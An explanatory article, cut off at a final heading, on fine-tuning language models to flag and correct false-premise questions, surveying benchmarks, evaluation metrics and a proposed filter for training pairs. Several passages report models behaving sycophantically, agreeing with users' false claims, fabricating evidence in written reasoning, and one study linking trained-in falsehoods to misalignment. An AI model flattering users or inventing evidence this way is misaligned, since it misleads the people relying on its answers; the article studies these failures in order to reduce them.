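# Fine-tuning a language model to flag and correct misleading questions

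## What misleading questions are and why models answer them

A misleading question is worded in a way that pushes towards a wrong answer, most often because it takes something false for granted. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, frequently answer such questions as though the false part were true. One way to reduce the problem is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples. Here, each example pairs a misleading question with a nearly identical clean one, which contains nothing false.

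*Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical pair of prompts, "List a software that is developed by Edison" and "List a software that is developed by Bill Gates". The Gates question is easy (the paper's annotators answered Windows XP). The Edison question has no answer, because Thomas Edison died in 1931, before software existed. A model might name a program anyway, which leaves the user's mistake uncorrected and adds another. Or it might say only that it can't help, and the user can't tell whether the question was faulty or the model didn't know the answer. The user needs the model to flag the mistake and correct it, by explaining that Edison was an inventor who worked before computers, so no such software exists, and that Windows XP is an example if the user meant Bill Gates.

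Sometimes it is unclear which part of a misleading question to correct. In "When did Zuckerberg start Google?", from the same collection, the mistake could be the person or the company. A good reply covers both by saying that Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1998 and that Mark Zuckerberg started Facebook in 2004.

### What a question takes for granted

A premise, which linguists call a presupposition, is something that a question takes for granted. The standard test for one, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), is to change the sentence around the suspected premise and see whether the premise is still implied. "China has stopped stockpiling metals" implies that China used to stockpile them, and so do the negation, "China hasn't stopped stockpiling metals", and the question, "Has China stopped stockpiling metals?" Someone who asks that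 question asserts nothing, but anyone who answers with a plain yes or no accepts that China used to stockpile metals.

Hu and colleagues turn this into a definition that a programmer could use. They write a fact as a triple of subject, predicate and object, and treat a question as a request for the missing part of a triple. "How many eyes does the sun have?" becomes `<<sun, has_property, eye>, quantity, ?>`. The question depends on the complete inner triple, which they call the support triple. A false-premise question has an incorrect support triple. The scheme suits facts about things and people, but it fits some of their own examples less well, such as "How to sit down while walking?", where the two actions are possible separately but not together.

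"Does the sun have eyes?" is not a false-premise question by this definition, because it asks whether the same false claim is true. "No" is a complete and correct answer, so there is nothing to flag.

A premise that the model can't verify needs yet another response. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) gives a model a passage about the Normans, then asks for the total population of 12 settlements with 400 inhabitants each. The passage doesn't contain these figures. The model can't tell whether they are right, so it would have to invent any "correction". It can instead say that the passage doesn't support the figures, and can add that they would give a total of 4,800.

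A question can also mislead through details it doesn't depend on. "Sydney is Australia's largest city and home to its most famous opera house. What is the capital?" contains no falsehood, and the answer is Canberra, but the first sentence makes a model more likely to answer Sydney. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Misleading Queries to Accurate Answers*, define misleading information partly by its effect, as inaccurate content in the input that can mislead a model while it reasons and writes. Their definition includes false details as well as false premises, but not true details that distract. False-premise questions are therefore only one kind of misleading question, a term that also covers questions with false or distracting details.

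### The corrective answer

The idea that a computer should correct a misleading question is older than language models. In *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978), the computer scientist Kaplan looked at what happened when people typed English questions into databases. In an exchange he imagined, a user asks which students got an F in CIS500 in spring 1977, and the database answers "None." The user then asks whether anyone failed the course ("No"), how many people passed it ("Zero"), and whether it was given that spring ("No"). Every answer is accurate, but the user needs four questions to learn that the course wasn't given.

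Kaplan's explanation starts from a convention of cooperative conversation that a question should leave the other person more than one possible direct answer. A question presupposes a proposition if every direct answer implies it. "What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" presupposes that John takes lessons, because naming any day implies that he does. Kaplan added a looser relation, presumption, in which every direct answer but one implies the proposition. "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" presumes that Sandy took them. If Sandy never did, "No" is literally true, but the person asking will conclude that Sandy took the exam and failed. Kaplan argued that in a cooperative conversation, failing to correct a false presumption confirms it. He called a reply that corrects it a corrective indirect response.

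His program, CO-OP, produced such responses mechanically. It represented a query as a graph of sets (students, grades, courses, departments) joined by relations. If the query returned nothing, CO-OP ran connected parts of the graph as separate queries until it found one that also returned nothing, then replied with something like "I don't know of any linguistics courses."

CO-OP had two advantages that a language model lacks. Its database determined what was true, and an empty result triggered the program's check. A language model never returns an empty result, because it can always produce a next word. Something else has to trigger the check, and the hope is that fine-tuning can provide it.

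### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model writes by repeating one operation. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, appends it and goes again. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts those probabilities with examples, each consisting of a question and the answer that the trainers want. For a question *q* and a target answer with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, *T* of them in all, the quantity to minimise is

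$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid q, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

averaged over the examples in a batch. Li and colleagues use a loss of this kind to train their models to answer. Suppose the target reply to the Edison question begins with the word "Edison", and the model gives that word a probability of 0.05. The word then adds −ln 0.05, about 3.0, to the sum. If training lifts the probability to 0.5, it adds about 0.7. Training consists of many small changes to the model's weights, each in the direction that lowers the total.

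The formula contains no term for truth or premises. A model learns to object to a question only to the extent that the target answers contain objections or the trainers make detection a separate task. Of the main methods, plain fine-tuning trains only on questions and right answers, while Li and colleagues' three-stage fine-tuning trains one model to detect a misleading question, then rewrite it correctly, then answer it.

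Changing every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory, so researchers often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA keeps each large weight matrix *W* fixed and learns a correction *BA*, the product of two thin matrices, which the model adds to *W*. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while two thin matrices of width 8 have 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. However, LoRA limits the changes that training can make.

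### Counting hits and false alarms

Recall is the share of misleading questions that the model flags. A model that objects to every question has perfect recall, so the evaluation needs a second score, precision. Precision is the share of flagged questions that are misleading, and flags on the rest are false alarms.

An audit from August 2026 shows how far apart these can lie. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the model of roughly 3 billion parameters that Apple runs on its devices and opens to app developers. They put 110 false-premise questions to it, along with 150 ordinary ones. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

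| | Declined or challenged | Answered as asked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False-premise questions | 34 | 76 |
| Ordinary questions | 1 | 149 |

The model objected to 34 of the 110 false-premise questions, a recall of 30.9%. On the other 69.1%, it made up an answer while reporting confidence of at least 80 out of 100. It also objected to 1 of the 150 ordinary questions, a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, so 34 of its 35 objections were correct, a precision of 97%. With far more ordinary questions in the test, the same false-alarm rate would have produced more false alarms and lower precision.

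The grader accepted bare refusals as well as corrections, so the 34 successes may include replies that were not very useful. On the same questions, three other small models made up answers far less often, at rates of 26.4% (Gemma-3-4B), 12.7% (Llama-3.2-3B) and 7.3% (Ministral-3B). They ran on different serving software, which makes the comparison less reliable, but this is unlikely to account for gaps of 40 to 60 points. Small size alone doesn't seem to explain the higher rate.

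### Why models go along

Hu and colleagues argue that models answer misleading questions because they have seen few examples to learn from, since people seldom write questions that contradict common knowledge. Their main evidence is that models failed on questions whose premises they could reject when asked directly. When asked "Are tigers' eggs bigger than chicken's eggs?", GPT-3 replied that tiger eggs are larger, Bloom that they are smaller, and Jurassic-1 that they are the same size. Yet all three answered correctly when asked whether tigers lay eggs. Hu and colleagues also noticed that the newly released ChatGPT already handled misleading questions well, and they suspected that the people who wrote its training examples had included some. If rarity is the cause, training on a modest number of examples should fix the problem.

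Tiger eggs are an extreme case, though. False premises from real users are usually much less odd, and models don't seem to treat them as odd at all. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used 1,000 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, half of them with a false premise. It measured how well a model's confidence in its answer separated the two halves, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Five models scored between 0.49 and 0.58. If the false-premise questions were unfamiliar to the models, one would expect at least some difference in confidence between the two halves.

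Another explanation comes from conversation, where speakers constantly presuppose things their listeners haven't heard before, and listeners usually go along. If someone says "I met Fred's sister" to a person who didn't know Fred had one, the listener will rarely object and will simply accept that Fred has a sister. The linguist Lauri Karttunen described this in 1974, writing that if the context falls short, "the listener is entitled and expected to extend it as required" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The philosopher David Lewis named it accommodation in 1979. A model trained on human writing would plausibly learn to do the same.

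People accommodate new information when it is unremarkable, but not when it is contentious. In a Stanford course handout, the linguist Potts gives the example "Why did you murder Prof. Jones?", which asks only for reasons and takes the murder as given. Few people would accommodate that. The account therefore predicts that models will accept plausible false premises, which fits the Reddit result. To explain the tiger eggs example, we must also assume that models learned to accommodate premises without learning well enough when not to.

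Madiraju took school arithmetic problems and attached to each question a premise that the problem did not support. Half of the premises supplied a number to calculate with, such as a price of $3 for each item that a man named Jones sells. The other half, such as a statement that Jones was born in Ohio, did not. Every question asked for the total in dollars. Across four models and 150 problems per condition, the models said that the question was unanswerable 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the premise supplied a number. When given the premise about Ohio, one model pointed out that the problem contained no financial information, but when given the invented price, it multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42.

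This result is hard to explain by rarity. A question that asks for a total in dollars based on someone's birthplace is surely the stranger text, yet the models handled it better. But Madiraju interprets the result cautiously, because his premises were unsupported rather than false, nobody had told the models to reject a user's premises, and a helpful person would take a stated price at face value. The experiment does show that whether a model objects depends heavily on whether it has anything to calculate with, and a false premise usually provides that.

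Models are also less likely to correct a false claim when it appears inside a task. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then within a routine task that included a background, an output format and an instruction discouraging unrequested comments. The models corrected 80 to 99% of the claims presented alone, but 19 to 90% of those corrections disappeared inside the task. GPT-5.1 went from correcting 96.3% of the claims to 10.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 99.0% to 68.3%. The design probably inflates the effect, because the instruction is close to a request for silence and each claim had up to ten task versions, though models typically stopped correcting it within one to four tries. The drop is still large, and it matters for fine-tuning because a model trained only on short, bare questions gets no practice at interrupting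 a task.

A final reason is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Someone who builds a claim into a question usually believes it, so agreeing is the easy way to please them. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) suggest sycophancy as a reason for their findings in newer models. They didn't test this separately, but their results look like what sycophancy would produce.

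### How newer models do

Sathyanathan and colleagues tested whether reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, would catch false premises that older models missed. They gathered about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, and turned each into five increasingly forceful requests: a neutral question, a question that hints at belief in the claim, a question that treats the claim as established, a request for an article supporting it, and a demand for such an article with citations. A language model classified each reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or neutral. Its classifications matched human judgements well, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.93.

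Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points. The reasoning models still failed to challenge 26% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 42% (GPT-OSS 20B) of the false claims, averaged over all five wordings, including the neutral one that presupposes nothing. At the most forceful wording, the models failed to challenge 37 to 70% of false claims. Writing a supporting article on request could be seen as advocacy rather than a sign that the model was fooled. This objection has some force for the two strongest wordings, but less for the milder ones, where agreement with the claims already rises.

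Part of the improvement may also come from the model rejecting more claims in general, whether true or false. With reasoning on, Qwen 3 8B went from rejecting 54.7% of false claims to rejecting 67.2%, but its accuracy on true claims fell from 76.8% to 69.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved much more on true claims (70.4% to 82.8%) than on false ones (71.6% to 73.2%). When Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 failures, they found that the written reasoning often made matters worse. In 43% of cases the model picked out supporting evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. In about 12%, nearly all at the two strongest wordings, it fabricated evidence.

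These were models available in December 2025, and some companies have since pulled well ahead of others. BullshitBench, a test that Arena describes, puts 100 nonsense questions from fields such as law and medicine to more than 80 models. Until the third quarter of 2025, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted such prompts at least half the time. Then Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus began to push back on more than 70% of them. Arena likewise puts the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models far ahead of everyone else's, and suggests that particular training choices account for the lead. (One of the three models that grade the answers is Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the other two come from OpenAI and Google.)

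In Anthropic's own tests, its models' honesty rates on false premises differed widely. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the company's report on Mythos Preview, lists rates of 80.0% for that model, 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The figures don't cover models released in the second half of 2026, which may well do better.

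## Checking whether the model already knows the premise is false

A model that goes along with a false premise may have learned the fact that contradicts it but fail to use it, or it may never have learned the fact. Fine-tuning on pairs is better suited to the first problem. A few hundred or a few thousand examples can teach a model a habit such as checking a premise against what it has learned before answering. They are a poor way to teach missing facts, because each example covers only one and learning new facts this way tends to worsen the model's recall of old ones.

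### A test with two questions

The check needs two questions for each premise. For "When did Zuckerberg start Google?", the tester first turns the premise into a direct question, "Did Mark Zuckerberg start Google?", and notes whether the model says no. The tester then asks the original question in a new conversation, so that the direct question doesn't give the game away. There are four possible outcomes, and each calls for something different:

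| | Corrects the misleading question | Answers it as asked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Rejects the premise when asked directly** | Nothing to fix | Train on this pair: the model has the fact and needs practice in using it |
| **Accepts the premise when asked directly** | Ask again in other words: the objection may be luck or habit | Don't train a correction: supply the fact another way, such as a web search |

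The apparent success at the bottom left, where the model objects to a premise it otherwise accepts, may just be a reaction to odd wording. If so, the model would also object to a clean question with the same wording.

### Knowledge that models have but don't use

Hu and colleagues' tiger eggs example comes from a pilot version of this test. They tested five models, four with about 175 billion parameters, on questions from their collection. Another question was "Which Chinese classic do you like best, Faustus or Hamlet?" Four models answered Faustus and the fifth answered both, but when asked directly, all five answered that the two plays are not Chinese classics. Hu and colleagues concluded that the models had the knowledge and that training only needed to activate it.

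A few examples can't show how common this is. The paper also states that every model answered the direct questions correctly, but MACAW, the smallest at 11 billion parameters, answered "Yes" to "Do tigers lay eggs?" After fine-tuning on false-premise questions, it got both tiger questions right. One yes-or-no answer isn't enough to tell why. MACAW may have had the fact all along and the direct question failed to bring it out, or the training may have made it more likely to deny anything that sounds strange.

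Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) made a much larger comparison in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*. They report that Llama-2-13b, a model with 13 billion parameters, answered 100% of 4,004 direct questions correctly but only 24.3% of the matching false-premise questions. They took facts such as films' release years from the public database Wikidata, asked the model for each one, and kept only the facts it got right, which is why it scored 100% on the direct questions. They then replaced the right year with a wrong one and inserted it into four question templates, so the 4,004 questions cover 1,001 facts.

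This selection makes sense for studying unused knowledge, but the result doesn't measure how often a model has the knowledge. In a second collection, about prizes, the selection reduced more than 900 facts to 457 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 237 for the 7-billion-parameter version. The models probably lacked many of the other facts.

The 24.3% is also an average of four very different results:

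| Template (each with a wrong year) | Llama-2-13b | Llama-2-7b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why was the film released in that year? | 52.1% | 78.9% |
| What was the film released in that year describing? | 42.1% | 41.5% |
| What was that year's film about? | 2.3% | 41.7% |
| Who are the main characters in that year's film? | 0.8% | 24.1% |

Yuan and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it contained the true year. A model that listed the right characters and never mentioned the year therefore failed, as did a model that rejected the year without knowing the right one. The low scores partly reflect how little the year matters to the question. The top row is the fairest, because the question is about the year itself, and there the larger model still failed 48% of the time on facts it had supplied when asked. (Yuan and colleagues went on to trace the errors to a few attention heads, small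 components of the network, and switch them off.)

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, provide better evidence because they measured knowledge instead of selecting for it. They used the published positions of four German parties on 38 political claims. They asked about each position in two forms, "Is it true that the party is in favour?" and "Is it true that the party is not in favour?", three times each, which gave six direct answers per fact. They also asked questions that took the wrong position for granted, such as whether voters had discovered that the conservative CDU/CSU wants to replace the euro with a German currency. Seven people classified the replies as rejecting the premise, accepting it or too vague to tell.

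When GPT-4o got all six direct answers right, it rejected the false premise in all three attempts on 52.7% of the questions. When it got none or only one right, it accepted the premise in all three attempts on 85.4%. Knowledge clearly helps, but GPT-4o still failed to reject the premise consistently on almost half of the questions for which it had the fact.

Of the two smaller models, Mistral-7B often accepted a false premise even when it had the fact. When it gave six correct direct answers, its most common result was still to accept the premise all three times. Llama-3-8B answered only 51.4% of the direct questions correctly, which is about chance, so it mostly lacked the facts. Some of the party positions may have been published after its training ended. Paired fine-tuning on this subject looks suitable for Mistral but not for Llama.

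Models can also ignore information they have been given. Madiraju found that when a question about a reading passage contained an invented premise, models sometimes attributed the premise to the passage before calculating with it. Since the models had the passage to check, a lack of information is an unlikely explanation.

### Why the direct question needs a true partner

Lachenmaier and colleagues asked direct questions in two opposite forms, one calling for a yes and the other for a no. GPT-4o answered 89.5% of the first kind correctly but only 63.6% of the second, and Mistral answered 80.1% and 43.1%. Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this difference to face-saving, the human habit of avoiding open disagreement. A tester who asks only questions that call for a no, such as "Did Zuckerberg start Google?", will therefore underestimate what an agreeable model knows.

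Under a fact-checking prompt, the bias can run the other way. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, gave models isolated premises from questions about cancer and from questions built on Wikidata, and asked whether each premise was true. With no documents to consult, two of the models scored as follows:

| | False premises rejected | True premises accepted | Average |
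| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, cancer | 96.0% | 15.5% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, cancer | 93.0% | 32.8% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wikidata | 92.3% | 26.0% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Wikidata | 92.3% | 74.0% | 83% |

Both models rejected nearly all the false premises, but a program that always answered "false" would reject all of them and score 50% on average across true and false premises. Three of the four averages are not far above that. Only Gemini's result on Wikidata facts suggests solid knowledge. Even with web search, Gemini accepted only 31% of the true premises in the cancer questions. Wang and colleagues think that models tend to reject whatever they can't verify.

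This weakens Hu and colleagues' pilot a little, since "no" was the right answer to both direct questions above. The models probably weren't answering "no" blindly, because they gave relevant explanations, including that tigers are mammals. Still, a test that scores only yes or no should include a true statement for every false one.

### Knowledge that models lack

Tiger eggs and famous films are easy cases. The evidence that models can recognize false premises that real people believe is much weaker. Benedikt Wagner's *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* found that models were about equally confident whether or not a Reddit question had a false premise. The paper also includes a more direct check, in which Wagner gave each model a question, asked, "Does the following question rest on a false or mistaken premise?", and recorded the probability that the model assigned to "no".

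He scored the results using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), as in the confidence comparison. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen false-premise question a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary question, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | AUROC of the premise check |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 |
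| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.67 |

An AUROC of 0.65 means a model puts the two questions in the right order 65 times out of 100. A simple classifier that looks only at which words a question contains reached 0.59, so the models did not do much better. Qwen2.5-3B, the one below chance, accepted nearly every question as sound. AUROC can also make a model look more useful than it is, because a correct ranking counts even if the model would accept both questions. Qwen2.5-7B gave ordinary questions an average 93% chance of being sound and false-premise questions 84%, so a 50% cut-off would have let most of the false premises through.

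The models may have known the facts despite these scores, because the prompt asked them to find the premise as well as judge it, while a direct question states the premise. Wagner also trained simple classifiers on the models' hidden states, the numbers a network computes while reading a question, and these reached 0.69 to 0.78. The models' yes-or-no answers therefore left some information unused, which Wagner used in a pilot to decide which questions to challenge. But even a classifier scoring 0.78 puts about one pair in five in the wrong order. All five models are small, and larger ones may well know more. For small models and everyday questions, though, missing knowledge is probably a large part of the problem.

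The model's knowledge is often partial. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 failures and found that the model expressed uncertainty in its written reasoning in 57% of them. In 82% of those uncertain cases, it introduced small errors while gathering evidence and then built on them. A model with partial knowledge might get the direct question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, which is a good reason to ask more than once.

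### What happens when the training facts are unknown

Suppose a training pair concerns an obscure treaty, and the target answer corrects the city where it was signed. A model that has never encountered the treaty can't tell which question in the pair is misleading. It can still lower its training loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually get.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, describe this as a blind guess, the one distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss across all unfamiliar examples:

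$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the target for example *i*, and *P* must be the same for every question. They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the trained model's answers drifted towards half B and half C, whatever the right answer was.

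The same reasoning gives a prediction for misleading questions. Let *p* be the share of unfamiliar training examples whose target is a correction, and *q* the probability that the model objects to an unfamiliar question. The average loss from this choice is

$$-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest at *q* = *p*. If the training set contains only misleading questions, *p* is 1 and the model learns to deny whatever it doesn't recognise. If every misleading question has a clean partner, *p* is 0.5 and the model learns to object to half of all unfamiliar questions, sound or not. Pairing limits the damage but doesn't remove it. This extends Kang and colleagues' result to a case they didn't test, and it assumes that the wording gives no clue to which question is misleading.

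The model may also learn to invent details. When Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the true answers to every question in a trivia set, it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When they replaced the training answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", the model gave that response more often as the test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to random questions, the model's use of the phrase no longer depended on what it knew. So the trainer has to find out which facts are unfamiliar to the model before training it to say "I don't know".

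Teaching a model facts it doesn't know can also damage its knowledge of facts it does. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues asked a model for each fact using many different prompts, then graded the fact on a four-level scale from "highly known" (the model was always right) to "unknown" (it was never right). According to the summary in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), the model made up more as the share of new knowledge in the training data increased.

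*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a follow-up by Guy Kaplan (not the author of CO-OP), Gekhman and colleagues, shows the damage in more detail. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and tracked its accuracy on other facts it already knew. This accuracy peaked at 93% during the first one or two passes through the data, as the model learned the question format. As it then began to learn the unknown facts, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. A model trained on the known facts alone ended at 95.8%.

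The cause seems to be confusion between similar names. After learning that Bergadena, a made-up city, is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning facts about random codes instead of plausible names did almost no damage, even with a million facts. False-premise questions are usually about people, places and works with ordinary names, so they are the kind of training data that does damage.

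LoRA, which one might expect to protect old knowledge because it leaves the original weights fixed, didn't help much. Kaplan and colleagues found that LoRA and several other ways of restricting weight changes left accuracy on the old facts at 78 to 84%, close to ordinary fine-tuning. Two other methods worked better:

- **Training only the attention layers**, which move information between words, kept accuracy on the old facts at 93.1%. The model learned the question format but only 1% of the unknown facts.
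- **Penalising drift from an earlier copy of the model** cut the loss of old knowledge to about 2 points, while the model still learned the new facts.

Training only the attention layers looks well suited to misleading questions, where the aim is to teach a habit rather than new facts, but Kaplan and colleagues didn't test it on such questions. Half of their training mixture was unknown facts, repeated until the model had learned them, so training on a small set of pairs for one or two passes should do less harm.

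### Does filtering help?

The most direct test of filtering comes from *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, in which Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tried to teach Google's Flan-PaLM models that a claim's truth doesn't depend on whether the user believes it. Each training example stated a claim, gave a user's opinion of it and asked the model to agree or disagree. To filter 100,000 examples, they asked each model about the claims without the opinions and dropped every example whose claim the model got wrong, so each model had its own training set.

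Wei and colleagues then tested the models on absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, that the user claimed to believe. The 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM rejected nearly all of them when its training examples had been filtered, but behaved erratically when they hadn't. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with every wrong sum with or without filtering. Wei and colleagues suggest that it had been guessing on the bare claims. With only two possible answers, it would have guessed right about half the time, and the filter would have kept those examples as though the model knew the answers.

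The experiment concerns stated opinions rather than hidden premises, and the filtering comparison left out the largest model. But the same reasoning applies to hidden premises, because a model can't learn to rely on its own knowledge over the user's wording from examples where it lacks the relevant knowledge.

### Wrong labels and repeated falsehoods

Sometimes a training pair contains an error that the model would not have made. An annotator may mark a true premise as false, or a fact may have changed since the annotator wrote the question. Training on that pair teaches the model to deny a true premise it would otherwise have accepted.

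*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) gives a reason to take such errors seriously. In its experiments, Qwen 3.6-27B was trained to assert false facts, then tested for how strongly it still favoured the true versions. The more strongly it favoured the true version, the more misaligned it was, meaning that it behaved in ways its developers would not want. It was least misaligned when the false fact had fully replaced the true one. This is a correlation across facts, and the training sets promoted falsehoods on purpose, so a few mislabelled pairs may not have the same effect. Still, the result suggests that labelling errors do the most harm on facts the model knows well.

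Another worry is that corrections expose the model to the falsehoods they correct. The risk depends on which words the training loss covers. When a model trains on whole documents, the loss covers every sentence, including a false claim that appears next to a warning that it is false. In supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers, the loss covers only the answer, so the model isn't trained to reproduce the premise in the question. The answer can still repeat that premise, as in "Zuckerberg did not start Google". Opening with the truth ("Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google") trains the model on the right association first. This precaution is easy to take, but it is inferred from how the loss works, not from an experiment on question-answer pairs.

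### A rule for filtering training pairs

These results suggest the following procedure, which the trainer should repeat for every model, since models know different things:

1. Write the false premise and its true counterpart as direct questions: "Did Mark Zuckerberg start Google?" and "Did Larry Page and Sergey Brin start Google?"
2. Ask each in three different wordings, every time in a new conversation.
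3. Ask an open question for any other fact in the target answer, such as "When was Google founded?" A model can know that a premise is false without knowing the details of the correction.
4. If all six yes-or-no answers and the open answers are right, keep the pair for training in correction.
5. If the model consistently contradicts the label, have a person check the label against a source.
6. Drop the remaining pairs, or keep a few and give both questions the same target, which says that the model can't confirm the premise.

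Asking about the true counterpart as well as the false premise guards against bias, because a model that always says yes or always says no gets only three of the six questions right. Repeating the questions also makes a lucky pass less likely. Six independent guesses would all be right 1 time in 64, compared with 1 in 2 for a single guess. The real protection is weaker because one model's answers aren't independent, so the wording should vary.

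Requiring six out of six is a judgement call. Wei and colleagues used one question per claim, and a trainer with few pairs might accept five out of six. It is also unclear whether to drop the unfamiliar pairs or relabel them. Dropping them is simpler, but it gives the model no practice with premises it can't judge. Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment suggests that "I don't know" targets can provide that practice.

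Finally, before fine-tuning, the trainer should ask the model the misleading questions from the pairs that passed the filter. If it already corrects nearly all of them, there is little left to teach. If few pairs passed, the model needs a source of facts, such as a search engine, more than fine-tuning.

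## Building the pairs of clean and misleading questions

If people write the misleading questions specifically for the training set, but the clean questions come from a search engine's logs, the two sets will differ in topic, length and grammar. A model can learn to tell them apart by these differences without checking any facts. It will then object to new questions because they resemble the invented ones, whether or not they are misleading.

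Pairs remove this shortcut. If each misleading question has a clean partner that differs only in the false part, whatever the two share is useless for telling them apart. Let *f* be any feature that has the same value for both questions in every pair, such as the topic. Each value of *f* then occurs equally often among misleading and clean questions, so

$$P(\text{misleading}\mid f)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

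and a model that relies on *f* does no better than a coin toss. To lower its loss, it has to use the words that differ.

Those words can still reveal the label. If the misleading question always has the stranger combination of words, such as "tigers" with "eggs", the model may learn to flag strange combinations instead of false premises. Who or what wrote the questions largely determines how well a set of pairs avoids this problem and how many of its labels are correct.

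### Pairs written by people

Hu and colleagues paired each false-premise question with a true-premise version because they expected annotators to fall into a fixed style that a model could recognise. Their collection, FalseQA, began with 29 false-premise questions that they wrote themselves and sorted into eight types of error. Twenty annotators then wrote the rest. Each wrote a question with an obvious false premise, inspired by a source word such as "software". The annotator then changed as few words as possible to make the premise true, explained what was wrong with the first question and answered the second. The explanation had to do more than negate the premise.

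| Type of error | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Property the thing lacks | 23.2% | How long has the Sun been transparent? |
| Impossible action | 19.7% | How far can a fish walk on the street? |
| Fact in the wrong setting | 19.6% | What causes Oda Nobunaga's death in the Odyssey? |
| Thing that can't exist | 11.3% | What's the most common color of human's wings? |
| Event that never happened | 8.3% | When did Zuckerberg start Google? |
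| Contradiction | 6.7% | How to sit down while walking? |
| False cause | 5.6% | Why the more water you drink, the more thirsty you are? |
| Position beyond the end of a list | 4.6% | What is the 50th largest province in China? |

The result was 2,365 pairs. The two questions in a pair are about equally long, at 10.6 and 10.4 tokens on average, so length does little to reveal which one is misleading. But each pair requires four pieces of writing, which makes this method slow and expensive, and nobody would ask most of the questions in earnest.

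Some edits also change more than they need to. One question asks where a tennis match "was launched in the 1200s", and its partner asks where the 2021 French Open took place. Both the event and the date change, so a model could learn from such a pair that early dates are suspicious. The written explanation also wrongly places the 1200s in the 12th century.

### Questions collected from users

Using real questions solves the problem of oddness. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) labelled 8,466 questions from the Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and found false premises in about a quarter of them. A typical question with a false premise is "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" Power plants don't store current, but it's much easier to think they do than to think that tigers lay eggs.

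To keep the cost down, Yu and colleagues relied on research that forum users had already done. Annotators saw each question with its most upvoted comment and judged whether the comment exposed a false premise. If it did, they wrote out the premise and a correction. Two annotators worked on each question, and a third settled disagreements.

This method relies on the crowd to upvote correct comments, and on annotators to guess what the person asking believed. One user asked how executives can sit on the boards of several large companies, and the top comment explained that boards meet only occasionally. The user may or may not have thought that a board seat was a full-time job. The share of false premises therefore depends on what the annotators count as one. Yu and colleagues report that another team working on the same forum counted only 10%, because it left out premises that the comments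 only partly rejected. Wang and colleagues hand-checked 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found about 13%, but with so small a sample the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%.

Xiong, Jia and Wong (2026), in *What Patients Really Ask*, collected medical questions and found that incorrect assumptions were much more likely to appear after earlier incorrect questions. A training set of isolated questions leaves out those earlier questions.

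The main drawback of collected questions for paired fine-tuning is that they have no clean partners. A trainer could write these partners from the corrections. For example, the partner of the power plant question might be "How do power plants match supply to demand without storing current?" Writing only the clean question would take less work than inventing both, though the two would often differ by more than one word.

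### Facts swapped by a program

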